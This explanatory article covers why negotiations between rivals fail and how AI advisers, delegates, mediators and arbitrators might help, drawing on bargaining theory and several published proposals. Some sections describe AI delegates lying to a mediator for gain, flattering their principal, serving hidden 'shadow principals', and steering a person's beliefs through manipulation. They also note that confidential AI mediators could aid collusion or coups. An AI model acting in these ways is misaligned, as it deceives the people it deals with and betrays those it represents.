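# AI-assisted bargaining and negotiation between rivals

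## Why do rivals miss deals that would leave both better off?

AI-assisted bargaining is the use of artificial intelligence to help parties with opposed interests reach an agreement. The parties may be two people haggling over a boat, companies in a patent suit or governments in a border dispute. An AI adviser recommends moves to one party, which makes the decisions itself. An AI delegate negotiates for one party and can commit it without asking for approval of each step. An AI mediator hears from all the parties and proposes agreements, but cannot impose them. People are interested in such help because negotiations often fail even when a deal would have suited everyone involved. The parties then go to court, go to war or enter a race, in which each side speeds up for fear of the other though all would prefer to slow down.

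How AI could help depends on why the talks fail. A tired negotiator who overlooks a good package needs a better way to search for one. But if each side gains by hiding the truth, the problem would remain even if both reasoned perfectly. This difference matters especially for AI that works for only one side. Human lawyers and agents practise loyal advocacy, which means they aim only for the best result for the client, as the client judges it. The central question about these proposals is whether AI that is loyal in the same way would make agreement more or less likely, and the answer depends on which obstacles matter most.

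### The parts of a bargain

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a boat and a buyer will pay up to 100. Each is a principal, the person, company or state whose interests are at stake, whether or not someone else negotiates for them. The 60 and the 100 are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and this range is the bargaining zone. The surplus, the total gain they share if they agree, is 40. At a price of 80 each gains 20, while at 95 the seller gains 35 and the buyer 5. If they reach an impasse, meaning they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

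Haggling over the price is value claiming, in which each party tries to take a larger share of a fixed surplus. Value creation enlarges the surplus. Suppose the buyer wants the boat before the summer and would pay 15 more to have it a month early, while early delivery costs the seller only 5. Adding early delivery to the deal raises the surplus from 40 to 50, and at a suitable price it is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. But creating value conflicts with claiming it. The seller has to learn how badly the buyer wants the boat to discover that early delivery is worth 15, and can then hold out for a higher price. A buyer who expects this may not mention the summer, and the parties then miss out on the extra 10.

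Impasses are common. In a survey that Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla ran for their research review, *Negotiation Impasses* (2022), people reported that 29% of their most recent negotiations had ended without agreement. The review also cites an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, of which 55% failed. An impasse is often the right result. If the buyer of the boat would pay only 50, the two should part. A party may also refuse an acceptable deal in order to look tough to the next customer. When Schweinsberg and colleagues asked people about their latest failed negotiation, 17% described an impasse that both sides wanted, 39% one that only one side wanted and 44% one that neither wanted. These answers are weak evidence because negotiators rarely know what the other side would have accepted. Schweinsberg and colleagues also warn that the standard laboratory exercises have much wider bargaining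 zones than, for example, car purchases do, and that their instructions push people toward agreement.

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) estimates how often negotiations fail when a deal would have left both sides better off. It covers about 265,000 negotiations over used cars at American wholesale auctions, between professionals who know the trade. When the highest bid falls short of the seller's secret minimum, the auction house carries offers back and forth between the two. Larsen inferred from the bids how much buyers value such cars, and used sellers' responses to the auction price to set limits on what they would accept. He estimated that in over half of the failed negotiations the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, and that the failures destroyed 12–23% of the available gains. *The losses from failed negotiations* (Larsen, 2019), a summary for general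 readers, put the loss at several hundred to more than 1,000 dollars a car, on cars that tend to sell for 6,000 to 10,000.

### Why fighting wastes value

War is a harder case than a car sale because the stakes are larger and no court can enforce a settlement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen at all. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, and they could have avoided those losses by adopting the eventual settlement before the war began.

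Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 20. A can then expect 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 20 = 20. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 40, and B prefers any that leaves it more than 20, so both prefer peace if A gets between 40 and 80. This range is the bargaining zone. In general, if A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, as fractions of the territory's value, the zone runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, which is the total that peace saves. A shift in military strength moves the zone without closing it. If A's chance of victory rises to 75%, the zone runs from 55 to 95.

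The result rests on three mild assumptions: there is a true probability that A would win, neither government likes risk for its own sake, and the stakes are divisible. Under these conditions, showing that each side expected a net gain from war is not enough to explain why they fought. A may expect a net gain of 40 from war and still do better by accepting a settlement worth 55. An explanation has to show what kept the parties from finding or keeping such a deal. Fearon found three candidates: private information that the parties have a motive to misstate, commitment problems, and stakes that the parties cannot divide.

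### Private information and the motive to misstate it

Private information is what one party knows about its own values or strength and the others do not. In the simplest case, it distorts the rivals' estimates of who would win a war. If A and B are dividing something worth 100, war would cost each of them 20, and both feel certain of winning, then each values war at 80 and no split can satisfy both. The same is true whenever their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 140%. But such optimism needs explaining, because two rational governments with the same facts should arrive at the same odds. If their odds differ, each must know something that the other does not, and they could in principle share what they know, correct their estimates and find a deal.

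Each side has a reason not to share information honestly. Suppose A and B are fighting over something worth 100 and agree that A would win 60% of the time, but A does not know whether a war would cost B 20 or only 5. A can safely demand 65, because even a B with low costs expects only 35 from fighting. If A demands 80, a B with high costs gives in and a B with low costs fights, which leaves A with an average of 40 after its own war costs. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's costs are high, demanding 80 is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 on average, which is more than the certain 65. A therefore demands 80 and accepts a 30% chance of war, even though A has calculated correctly and both sides would have accepted a split at 65 whatever B's costs were.

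B cannot solve this by announcing its costs. It would claim low costs in either case to get a smaller demand, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves, for a general version of this game, that announcements that carry no penalty change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. A signal is informative only if a less determined government would not have been willing to send it. Mobilising troops and making a public pledge that would ruin a leader who broke it both meet that test. Such moves can convince an opponent, but they can also start the war.

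Rivals can miss a deal when one side knows something it cannot convincingly or safely share. In July 1914 Russian diplomats told Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warnings were true but had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier Russia had refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders felt almost sure of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon explains that Japan could not use this knowledge in negotiations because the Russians would not have believed a bare assertion, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning less likely.

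Lawsuits follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Plaintiff and defendant can save the cost of a trial by settling, but each knows things about the strength of its case that it would rather hide or exaggerate. Unlike states, they have a court that will enforce the settlement.

### Promises that will not hold

A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This can happen even when neither side has secrets. Suppose that A and B dispute a province that yields 10 a year, and that both value each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 100 today. War again costs each side 20, and the winner keeps the province for good. A has a 30% chance of winning now, but will have a 60% chance from next year.

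If they fight now, B can expect 70 − 20 = 50 and A only 30 − 20 = 10, so both would do better with a permanent split worth 60 to B and 40 to A. But A will have no reason to honour that split next year. B will then expect no more than 40 − 20 = 20 from a war, so it will accept a cut in its share to 20. The most A can give B today is the whole of this year's income, 10, and the prospect of 20 next year is worth 18 now. The total of 28 is far less than 50, so B attacks, though neither side has made a mistake or hidden anything. B fights to avoid the worse peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A to invade.

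Fearon thinks this logic played a part in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would not have bound Russia once it was strong. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to take risks. In principle, a rising power can remedy the problem by handing over some of the sources of its new strength. European states once expected a neighbour that gained territory to allow them compensating gains.

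The advantage of striking first can leave no deal that both sides prefer to war. If A would win 85% of the wars it started and only 35% of those B started, and each side would lose the equivalent of 20% of the stakes by fighting, then A needs at least 65% of the stakes not to attack. B, which wins 65% of the time when it moves first, needs at least 45%, and the two shares add up to 110%. Disputes over strategic land raise a different problem, because the concession itself changes the balance of power. The Winter War began in 1939 after Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns did not trust him to stop there.

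### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. If neither possible outcome falls inside the bargaining zone, the sides may fight even though both would have preferred a split. Fearon finds this explanation coherent but less persuasive than the others, because parties can usually add money, link the dispute to another issue, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Alaska and Louisiana, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. When leaders cannot use such methods, the cause is mostly domestic politics or custom. In 1870, for example, nobody would have accepted two kings of Spain who alternated. A lottery over a throne also works only if the loser respects the draw, which is a commitment problem.

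### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In the example of B's unknown costs, a safe settlement existed, but A gambled on a better one. Many negotiators have no safe settlement, because neither side knows whether there is a bargaining zone. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved a well-known negative result about this situation in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know what an object is worth to themselves, but know only the range of values the other might have. If the two ranges overlap, so that either party might value the object more, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values it more, as long as each party pursues its own interest, takes part only if it expects not to lose, and receives no money from outside.

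In the standard example, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Chatterjee and Samuelson proposed a simple procedure for such cases in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Each side submits a sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. Otherwise, they don't trade.

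Neither side does best by offering exactly what the item is worth to it. If the seller raises the asking price a little, the price rises by half that amount in every sale that still goes through, but the seller loses the sales in which the bid barely met the old asking price. The asking price that balances these two effects is 2c/3 + 1/4, where c is the seller's cost. The same reasoning gives a bid of 2v/3 + 1/12, where v is the buyer's value. These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its strategy alone. The bid reaches the asking price only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

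A seller who needs at least 60 for a boat, on a scale of 100, asks for 65. A buyer who would pay up to 100 bids 75, and the boat sells for 70. If the buyer would pay only up to 80, they bid about 62 and the sale fails, although a price of 70 would have left each of them 10 better off.

If the two traded whenever v exceeded c, their expected gain would be 1/6. In the equilibrium it is 9/64, about 84% as much. They miss seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades, but only those with the least to gain.

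Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary, self-financing procedure does better here. Their argument starts from the revelation principle. For any procedure in which the parties follow their best strategies, however elaborate, there is an equivalent one in which each party reports its value in confidence to a coordinator, who works out what that party would have done in the original procedure and carries out the result. A party that lied to the coordinator would in effect be choosing a strategy it had already rejected. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only needed to examine procedures in which honest reporting is each party's best strategy.

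Honesty has a price, however. A buyer with a high value could always pose as one with a lower value and pay less, so the procedure must leave that buyer at least as much profit as the pose would bring. The same holds for a seller with a low cost. In the uniform case these necessary profits come, on average over the trades, to 1 − v for the buyer and c for the seller. The surplus v − c has to cover both, since nobody else is paying:

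v − c ≥ (1 − v) + c on average, and therefore v − c ≥ 1/2 on average.

If the parties traded whenever v exceeded c, the average surplus per trade would be only 1/3. The procedure must therefore block some worthwhile trades, and blocking those with the smallest surplus loses the least. Blocking every trade with a surplus below 1/4 raises the average to exactly 1/2, and the sealed offers already block exactly these trades.

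Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 to make the missing trades happen. That equals all the possible gains combined, and it would recover only the last 16% of them. A broker who controls the trade and wants a profit would leave more gains unrealized, since the broker's most profitable procedure allows a sale only when the surplus is at least 1/2, which captures half the possible gains.

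The theorem is relevant to AI because it applies whether the parties make one offer, exchange a thousand counteroffers, or send confidential reports to a computer. It also assumes that the parties already reason perfectly, so extra intelligence cannot get them past the limit. The theorem does not apply if everyone knows that the seller would accept 60 and the buyer would pay 100, since any fixed price in between would then work. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a party's wealth has no effect on what it will pay, and found that efficient trade is then possible if private information does not change the parties' preferences too strongly.

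The 84% figure applies to the uniform case, and other beliefs about the two sides' values give other figures. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, showed that the best feasible procedure captures at least half of the possible gains whatever the distributions of values, and barely more than half for some of them. Earlier work had only placed the worst case between 32% and 74%. This guarantee applies only to the ideal procedure, which someone would have to design knowing exactly how likely each value is, and real bargainers don't know that.

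### What people do when they talk

Ordinary people sometimes capture more of the gains from a deal than any equilibrium allows. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that pairs did so in a sealed-offer game of this kind when they could communicate before making their offers, above all when they met face to face, because they used the conversation to settle on a single price that reflected both their values. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) found that pairs who could communicate reached 98% efficiency, and attributed this to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one player reveals something and the other answers in kind.

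These results are consistent with the theorem, which assumes that parties shade the truth whenever they can gain by it. Many of the players evidently did not. The medium also seems to matter. Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Screens*, had pairs bargain over a joint decision and found that the share of efficient decisions fell by 22.5 percentage points when the bargaining moved from face-to-face meetings to digital channels, while purely self-interested behaviour more than quadrupled. Larsen's car dealers, who also bargained at a distance and did so professionally, fell far short of 98%. If candour between people explains much of the success in the laboratory, then a negotiator that never gives anything away without getting something in return could bring back the losses the theorem predicts.

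When rivals won't disclose their private information, delay sometimes reveals it. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (not Chatterjee and Samuelson's similarly titled paper), this information comes out gradually as the parties bargain, and sooner when delay hurts them more. A seller who holds out for another month shows that waiting hurts less than conceding would. This limits the benefit of faster bargaining. Software can cut the time between offers to a second, but holding out for a second reveals almost nothing about a party's patience.

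### Ordinary obstacles

Private information alone explains little of the waste at the car auctions. Larsen estimated that, with the buyers and sellers he studied, the best feasible procedure would fall short of perfect efficiency by only about 9 to 59 dollars a car. The actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by 377 to 1,123 dollars for cars that dealers sold and by 223 to 834 dollars for cars from large fleets. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, since the ideal procedure requires knowledge that no auction house has and rules that busy traders might not follow. Back-and-forth offers may also be a bad method, or the dealers may have settled into bad habits in using it. Even so, the theorem doesn't account for most of the loss in this market, which leaves room for help.

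Rivals miss some deals because they don't search enough of the possible terms. Negotiators may run out of time before they find terms both would accept. A contract with ten open issues and five options on each allows nearly ten million packages, and two people in a meeting will consider only a handful. They may not search at all if they believe that whatever one side gains the other must lose. For example, a buyer might assume that the seller's preferred delivery date is bad for the buyer, and never find out that an early date would suit both.

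Overconfidence can prevent settlements in court as well as in war. Suppose a plaintiff sues for 100 and each side would pay 10 in legal costs. If both think the plaintiff has a 55% chance of winning, any settlement between 45 and 65 is better for both than a trial. If the plaintiff thinks the chance is 70% and the defendant thinks it is 40%, the plaintiff will take no less than 60 and the defendant will pay no more than 50, so no settlement satisfies both. This can happen even if they have read the same file. Fearon distinguishes this kind of disagreement from the kind caused by private information, and suspects it may be the larger cause of disagreement between states about their relative strength. If private information were the main cause, leaders should lower their estimates of their own chances when an opponent refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case in which a leader had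 done so.

In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023), participants negotiated with a confederate, an assistant of the experimenters who followed a set pattern of concessions. Hard bargaining with small concessions made impasses more likely. Small concessions offer the other side less, and they also break the custom of answering a concession with a matching one. The study separated these two explanations and found that the lower value drove the effect, partly by making participants angry and partly by leading them to conclude that the other side did not want a deal. That conclusion can easily be wrong. In the sealed-offer game, every sensible seller asks for more than their reservation value, unless their costs are too high for any sale. A buyer who takes such a demand for bad faith will walk away from a seller who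 was ready to trade.

More intelligence or speed would do most about obstacles of effort and judgement, and least about those that arise from the parties' interests.

| Obstacle | How it blocks a deal | Could more intelligence or speed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The parties stop before they reach terms inside the zone | Largely |
| Many issues at once | The parties examine only a few of the possible packages | Largely, if they reveal what matters to them |
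| Belief that one side's gain is the other's loss | Nobody looks for terms that help both | Largely |
| Overconfidence | Each side reads the same evidence in its own favour, and the zone seems to vanish | Largely, if both sides trust the same estimate; two rival estimates may leave them as far apart as before |
| Anger and misread motives | One side takes hard bargaining for a refusal to deal | Partly: a calm adviser can offer another reading, but the principal may stay angry |
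| Stakes that seem indivisible | No available outcome falls inside the zone | Partly: a wider search may turn up side payments or links to other issues, but domestic politics can still rule them out |
| Private information with a motive to misstate it | Each side shades its claims or gambles on the other's weakness | No. Facts that the other side can check would help, and so would candour |
| Need to prove patience or resolve | Only costly delay or risky action convinces the other side | No. Faster offers prove less |
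| Commitment problem | A party expects the other to break the deal once it is stronger | Not without enforcement, or terms that keep the balance of power steady; intelligence may help to design such terms |
| No bargaining zone | No terms suit both parties | Nothing to remove, though a quick discovery saves time |

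## What have people proposed that AI do in a negotiation?

Proposals for AI in negotiation range from a private coach for one party to an arbitrator whose ruling binds all parties. They differ in who suggests the terms, who decides, and whose interests the AI serves.

### Five roles

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared the adviser and the delegate with a third way for an AI to help one party: a coach, which waits for the person to draft an offer and criticises it before it goes out. In the sale of the boat, an adviser might tell the seller to ask for 90. A coach would notice that the seller was about to ask for 65 and point out that the buyer seems to be in a hurry. A delegate would sell the boat on the seller's behalf. Zhu and colleagues ran all three on the same model, so that the AI's skill stayed the same and only the division of labour changed.

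Human mediators differ over whether they should suggest terms. *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing AI agents in talks among several parties, describes both approaches in its instructions for a simulated moderator. A facilitative mediator asks open questions, restates what people have said in more useful words, and leaves them to find their own solution. An evaluative mediator gives opinions on the merits and may predict what a court would decide. Many proposals for AI go further and have the software search for a deal.

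An arbitrator serves all sides, as a mediator does, but its ruling binds them. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) offer what they call an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both parties have to opt in, and they check that the AI has understood their submissions. Despite its name, the system only advises a human arbitrator, who reviews its proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award. According to AAA-ICDR's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), cases in early tests were resolved 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less.

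| Role | Who proposes the terms | Who decides | Whom the AI serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | The principal, whose draft the AI criticises | The principal | One party |
| Adviser | The AI | The principal | One party |
| Delegate | The AI | The AI, within the authority that the principal gave it | One party |
| Mediator | The AI, or the parties with its help | The parties, each of which can refuse | All parties |
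| Arbitrator | Each party argues for its own outcome | The AI, or a human who reviews its draft | All parties, under rules they accepted beforehand |

The last column describes the intention, and practice may differ. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn of "shadow principals", the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an AI may serve alongside its user's. Much depends on who supplies the AI. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues contrast an agent that users bring with them with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the marketplace lends to its customers. The marketplace's agent takes less effort to set up and has better access to data, but it may steer a buyer towards whatever earns the marketplace most, even while negotiating in the buyer's name.

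### Forethought's design for delegates and a mediator

Forethought's 2026 article *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system that gives each party its own AI and puts a neutral one between them. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The delegate first interviews the principal, who speaks openly about what they want. It also reads the background documents and asks about the points it is least sure of. If the boat's buyer mentions a trip in July, the delegate might ask how much an extra month on the water is worth. It uses the answers to model the principal's preferences so that it can judge offers the principal has never considered. It then predicts how the talks will probably go and picks the strategy that will get the most for its side. Forethought wants developers to train delegates to advocate loyally for the principal,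 getting results that are good by the principal's own standards.

The delegates talk through a mediator run by a trusted third party. The mediator can hear a secret from one side without passing it on, and it searches for deals that all the parties would think well of. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests a mediator with open code and cryptographic protection. The boat's buyer had reason to hide the wish for early delivery from the seller, but the buyer's delegate can tell the mediator that the buyer would pay up to 100 for the boat and 15 more to have it early. The seller's delegate reports that the seller needs 60, plus 5 for delivering early. The mediator proposes early delivery at a price of 90. Each side gains 25, compared with 20 from a plain sale at 80, and the seller never learns that the buyer would have paid 115.

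In Forethought's sketch, an AI "delegate" negotiates for a principal and checks back when something important comes up and it isn't confident what the principal wants. At the end it returns with a proposal and an analysis of the trade-offs, including why it would be hard to get more. The principal still approves the final deal, so the AI has a delegate's freedom during the talks but only advises on the outcome.

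Forethought makes three concessions about this design. One is that lying to the mediator will sometimes benefit a party. If the buyer's delegate reports that early delivery is worth only 7, a mediator that splits the reported surplus equally will propose a price of 86, and the buyer's gain rises from 25 to 29. The lie is risky, because if the delegate had claimed a value of 4, the mediator would have dropped early delivery as not worth its cost, and the buyer would have gained only 20. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a mediator could make honesty the best policy only by giving up some good deals. Forethought hopes instead for a system in which lies rarely help, gain little, or help only in cases that are hard to identify. People may well give up on working out when to lie, since the answer depends on so many details. A capable delegate told to get the best result might not,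 so this difficulty may deter less lying as delegates improve. Reputation could also discourage lying, since a delegate may have to face the same mediator again.

The design also needs strong security, because a mediator that holds both sides' secrets is a single target for attackers. Forethought accepts that the protection needed for high-stakes talks isn't possible today, and suggests that people practise first on small matters, such as the temperature of an office.

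Aligning a delegate with its principal's deeper interests is also an unsolved problem. A delegate may learn to please its principal in the short term, for example by praising an unrealistic asking price because the seller enjoys hearing it. Forethought thinks current methods are good enough for many purposes, but not all. Having only a few suppliers is another risk. If both delegates and the mediator run on the same model, a bias or blind spot in that model affects everyone in the negotiation, and no one is in a position to notice it.

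Forethought also proposes a cheap AI arbitrator, because a deal is worth little if disputes about it are too expensive to settle. The arbitrator would first read the contract and have the parties confirm its interpretation. If a dispute arose, it would collect records, interview both sides, consider the strongest arguments for each and explain its ruling. It could carry out the ruling by releasing money the parties had set aside. A dissatisfied party could pay a small fee for a second look, a larger one for human review, and finally go to court. Forethought notes that AI systems can't yet properly weigh conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world. The AAA-ICDR's construction cases partly avoid this problem because they need no hearing. Forethought's article also covers AI that helps large groups find common ground and AI that checks, without exposing the parties' secrets,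 whether they are keeping an agreement.

### Letting AIs compete while people think

Forethought's delegate depends on a principal who can say what they want. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for his work on training models with human feedback, considered principals who don't yet know what they want and would fall behind if they stopped competing to work it out.

Christiano proposes letting competition between rivals continue while keeping it from shaping their deliberation. By deliberation he means thinking about what we want, learning about the world and resolving our disagreements. Competition includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, running advertisements and fighting wars. He expects AI to make competition faster and more complicated, and he fears that people will then hand decisions to whichever AI is available first and adopt whatever beliefs spread most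 easily. Rivals could agree to pause, but a real pause would have to stop economic development as well as fighting, since growth could give one of them an advantage later. Under his proposal, each rival would rely on an AI to earn money, make deals, keep them safe and, if necessary, fight for them. The rivals would take as long as they needed to decide what mattered to them, and then tell their AIs how to use the influence they had built up.

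Critics replied that if Alice's AI does what Alice intends, Bob can win by changing what she intends. He might have his AI talk to her for years, in conversations that look like any others, until she adopts his ideology. Christiano answered that Alice would have an AI too, and that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. Suppose Bob's AI thinks of several natural remarks and sends the one most likely to move Alice in the direction he wants. Alice's AI can see which way the remark pushes her, but a single message proves little because it can't see the remarks that Bob's AI rejected. Over time, though, it would notice that her errors were all in the same direction.

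This defence assumes that the two AIs are about equally capable. It is also weaker when the right answer depends on things that other people know but Alice and her AI don't. The critics worried most about philosophical questions, where nobody has a reliable way to spot a bad argument. Christiano had said from the start that he wasn't sure persuasion had any clean solution. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately for a long time, but they would learn nothing from each other, and one of them might come back hostile.

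In a strange enough situation, Alice may also not know what she wants, and the AI may be unable to guess. Someone then has to deliberate during the competition, which the plan is meant to avoid. The plan partly avoids this problem because money and security are useful for almost any goal, so Alice can choose her goals later. But in a bargain the AI has to decide what to give up, and it can't safely sell a forest if Alice hasn't decided whether she cares about forests. Christiano would have the AI act on its best estimate of what she would conclude after ideal reflection, but he admitted that nobody has a definition of ideal reflection.

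The critics also objected that conflict spreads, because each side looks for moves the other hasn't imagined and new technology keeps supplying them. They expected that without strong limits, the conflict would overwhelm the people the AIs were supposed to protect. Christiano's plan requires AIs good enough to shield the people they represent from its effects. His tentative best guess was that AIs would quickly reach agreements to protect people who wanted to take their time.

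Before they know who will come out ahead, Alice and Bob would both gladly promise that the winner will treat the loser with respect, but once Alice has won, she has no reason to sign such an agreement. Christiano suggested that if they had too little time to settle the details, they could agree not to look at the result until they had reached a fuller agreement. Alternatively, the winner could later divide the resources according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to before knowing the result. He called these ideas weird, and they still need someone to make the winner keep the promise.

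The critics also thought that competition keeps people's reasoning sound, because groups with absurd beliefs tend to lose influence. Christiano agreed in part. He guessed that the future would lose roughly a fifth of its potential value to bad deliberation, while one critic put the loss at well over half. Christiano was particularly concerned that people might use AI to lock in their mistakes permanently, and he leaned towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make easy. Such a limit would also apply to AI delegates, which are useful partly because of the commitments they can make.

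### Bargaining that costs almost nothing

Economists have proposed a more everyday use. Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were free, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private contract, without a regulator. In practice there are transaction costs, the expense of finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Suppose a lorry driver would save 3 dollars by cutting through a street of twenty homes, and each household would put up with the fumes for 10 cents. If the driver paid the street 2 dollars, he would gain a dollar and no household would be worse off, but a dollar is too little to make negotiating with twenty households worthwhile. The town therefore either bans lorries or lets them all through.

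Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI delegates could bargain on people's behalf. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind. The delegate of a family whose child has asthma would ask a higher price for a lorry to drive past, and the lorry's delegate would pay it or take another route. If a neighbour went into labour, everyone's delegates could drop their price to zero and clear the road. A general ban can't distinguish these cases. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, the British research funding agency, similarly proposes AI agents that faithfully represent people and negotiate and verify agreements for them.

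Shahidi and colleagues explain why AI agents would bargain differently from people. People want to finish because their time is scarce, whereas an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can run many negotiations at once and start them far earlier. It could, for example, approach landlords in January 2026 about a summer 2027 rental. Agents could also ask questions that the people they represent would rather not ask. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but fear what the employer would infer from the question. If both sides let their agents ask any lawful question, in confidence and without penalty, the applicant can find out.

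Even if AI removes the time and effort of bargaining, people still have the same reasons to hide what they would accept. The problem is severe for a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, because any one of them can hold out for an exorbitant price. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the least they would accept. The software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and all the owners receive the same price. He argues that owners then do best by being honest, since overstating their minimum can prevent the deal and won't raise their payment.

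This isn't true for everyone. Suppose three owners would accept 10,000, 20,000 and 60,000 dollars, and the developer can afford 300,000 in total. If all three must agree and receive the same price, the most reluctant owner sets that price at 60,000. If that owner claims to need 90,000, the total rises from 180,000 to 270,000, which the developer can still afford, and the owner gains 30,000. Krier would also charge owners a regular fee in proportion to the price they name, and make any coalition that blocks a project compensate those who lose as a result. These measures would discourage bluffing, but someone has to set the fee and estimate the losses, which restores some of the central planning he wants to avoid.

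Krier says bargaining can't settle everything. People have to know who starts with which rights, for example whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours a right to make noise. The answer affects more than who pays whom, because a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply for lack of cash. Krier leaves this choice to existing law and democratic politics. He would also have courts enforce the contracts and the state forbid some acts outright, since nobody can bargain with a terrorist who means to release a pathogen. He argues that public records of every deal would make it more politically damaging for governments to break their own promises. That may restrain a government that faces elections, but it gives little protection against a foreign one.

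Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious about the overall effect, and consider it an empirical question whether people will end up better off. When AI made it easy to write a tailored job application, employers received so many that it became harder to pick the right candidate. The effort of applying had also signaled that the applicant wanted the job. Firms may respond to skilled agents by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to do so.

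### When the gains are very large

AI may also strengthen the case for cooperation by greatly increasing what there is to share. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls this prospect Paretotopia, after the Pareto improvement. If technology can make every party vastly richer, each has much more to lose by fighting than to gain by taking the others' share.

Suppose two rivals each have 50 units of wealth, and cooperation would multiply the total by 1,000, giving each of them 50,000. If one instead tries to seize everything, the winner gets 100,000 and the loser stays at 50. Suppose also that each doubling of wealth matters equally to them, so that going from 50 to 100 is worth as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. Cooperation then brings each rival about ten doublings and victory brings about eleven, so a rival should fight only if its chance of winning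 is above about 10/11, or 91%. If cooperation only doubled everyone's wealth, the threshold would be 50%. In general, when cooperation brings n doublings, the threshold is n/(n + 1), which approaches 100% as n grows.

The result depends on how the parties value wealth. For a ruler who values every extra unit equally, the threshold stays at about 50% however large the gains are. A ruler who wants supremacy over the rival may not care about the gains at all. Larger gains also don't make promises credible, so the commitment problem remains. They do reduce the problem of private information. If the gains far exceed any doubt about what each side would accept, everyone knows that a bargaining zone exists, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies.

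### Misuse

Forethought highlights the danger that a deal can please everyone who signs it and still harm others. A mediator that lets two companies settle a lawsuit without revealing their secrets could also help them fix prices. Forethought mentions AI companies colluding against the rest of society, criminal networks, and a small group plotting a coup. Plotters have to find one another and test each other's willingness without giving themselves away, and a confidential matchmaker would make that easier. Forethought observes that, to prevent such plotting, tyrants have limited people's ability to form networks. Making the tools less private would hinder conspirators, but it would give companies and governments more to spy on.

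Richer parties may also benefit first. Negotiation and arbitration by AI could use a lot of computing power, which wealthy actors can afford. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt the tools quickly, while governments and large groups of the public are likely to be slower. A cartel might then coordinate long before its customers could. Krier expects the cost to fall towards zero and proposes "agent vouchers" until it does. Shahidi and colleagues say that performance might instead depend on computing power, and the price of a good agent might rise with the stakes. Forethought also worries that automated deals could displace the social habits that now reward decent behaviour, and leave people more selfish.

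Forethought still favours building some of these tools because it thinks someone will build them anyway, and that societies may need them to coordinate against the same abuses and to manage the arrival of more powerful AI. It sees little risk in open systems that help a group reach a decision. It worries mainly about confidential tools, which are also the ones that rivals with secrets need most.

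## Does a loyal AI advocate on each side help or hinder a deal?

Most proposals for AI in negotiation give each party its own AI representative, and Forethought wants that representative to be a loyal advocate. Loyal advocates might reach more deals than people do, because the parties would trust them with the facts that make a good deal possible. But they might also reach fewer, because a loyal advocate has no reason to make a concession it can avoid.

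### What loyalty adds and what it costs

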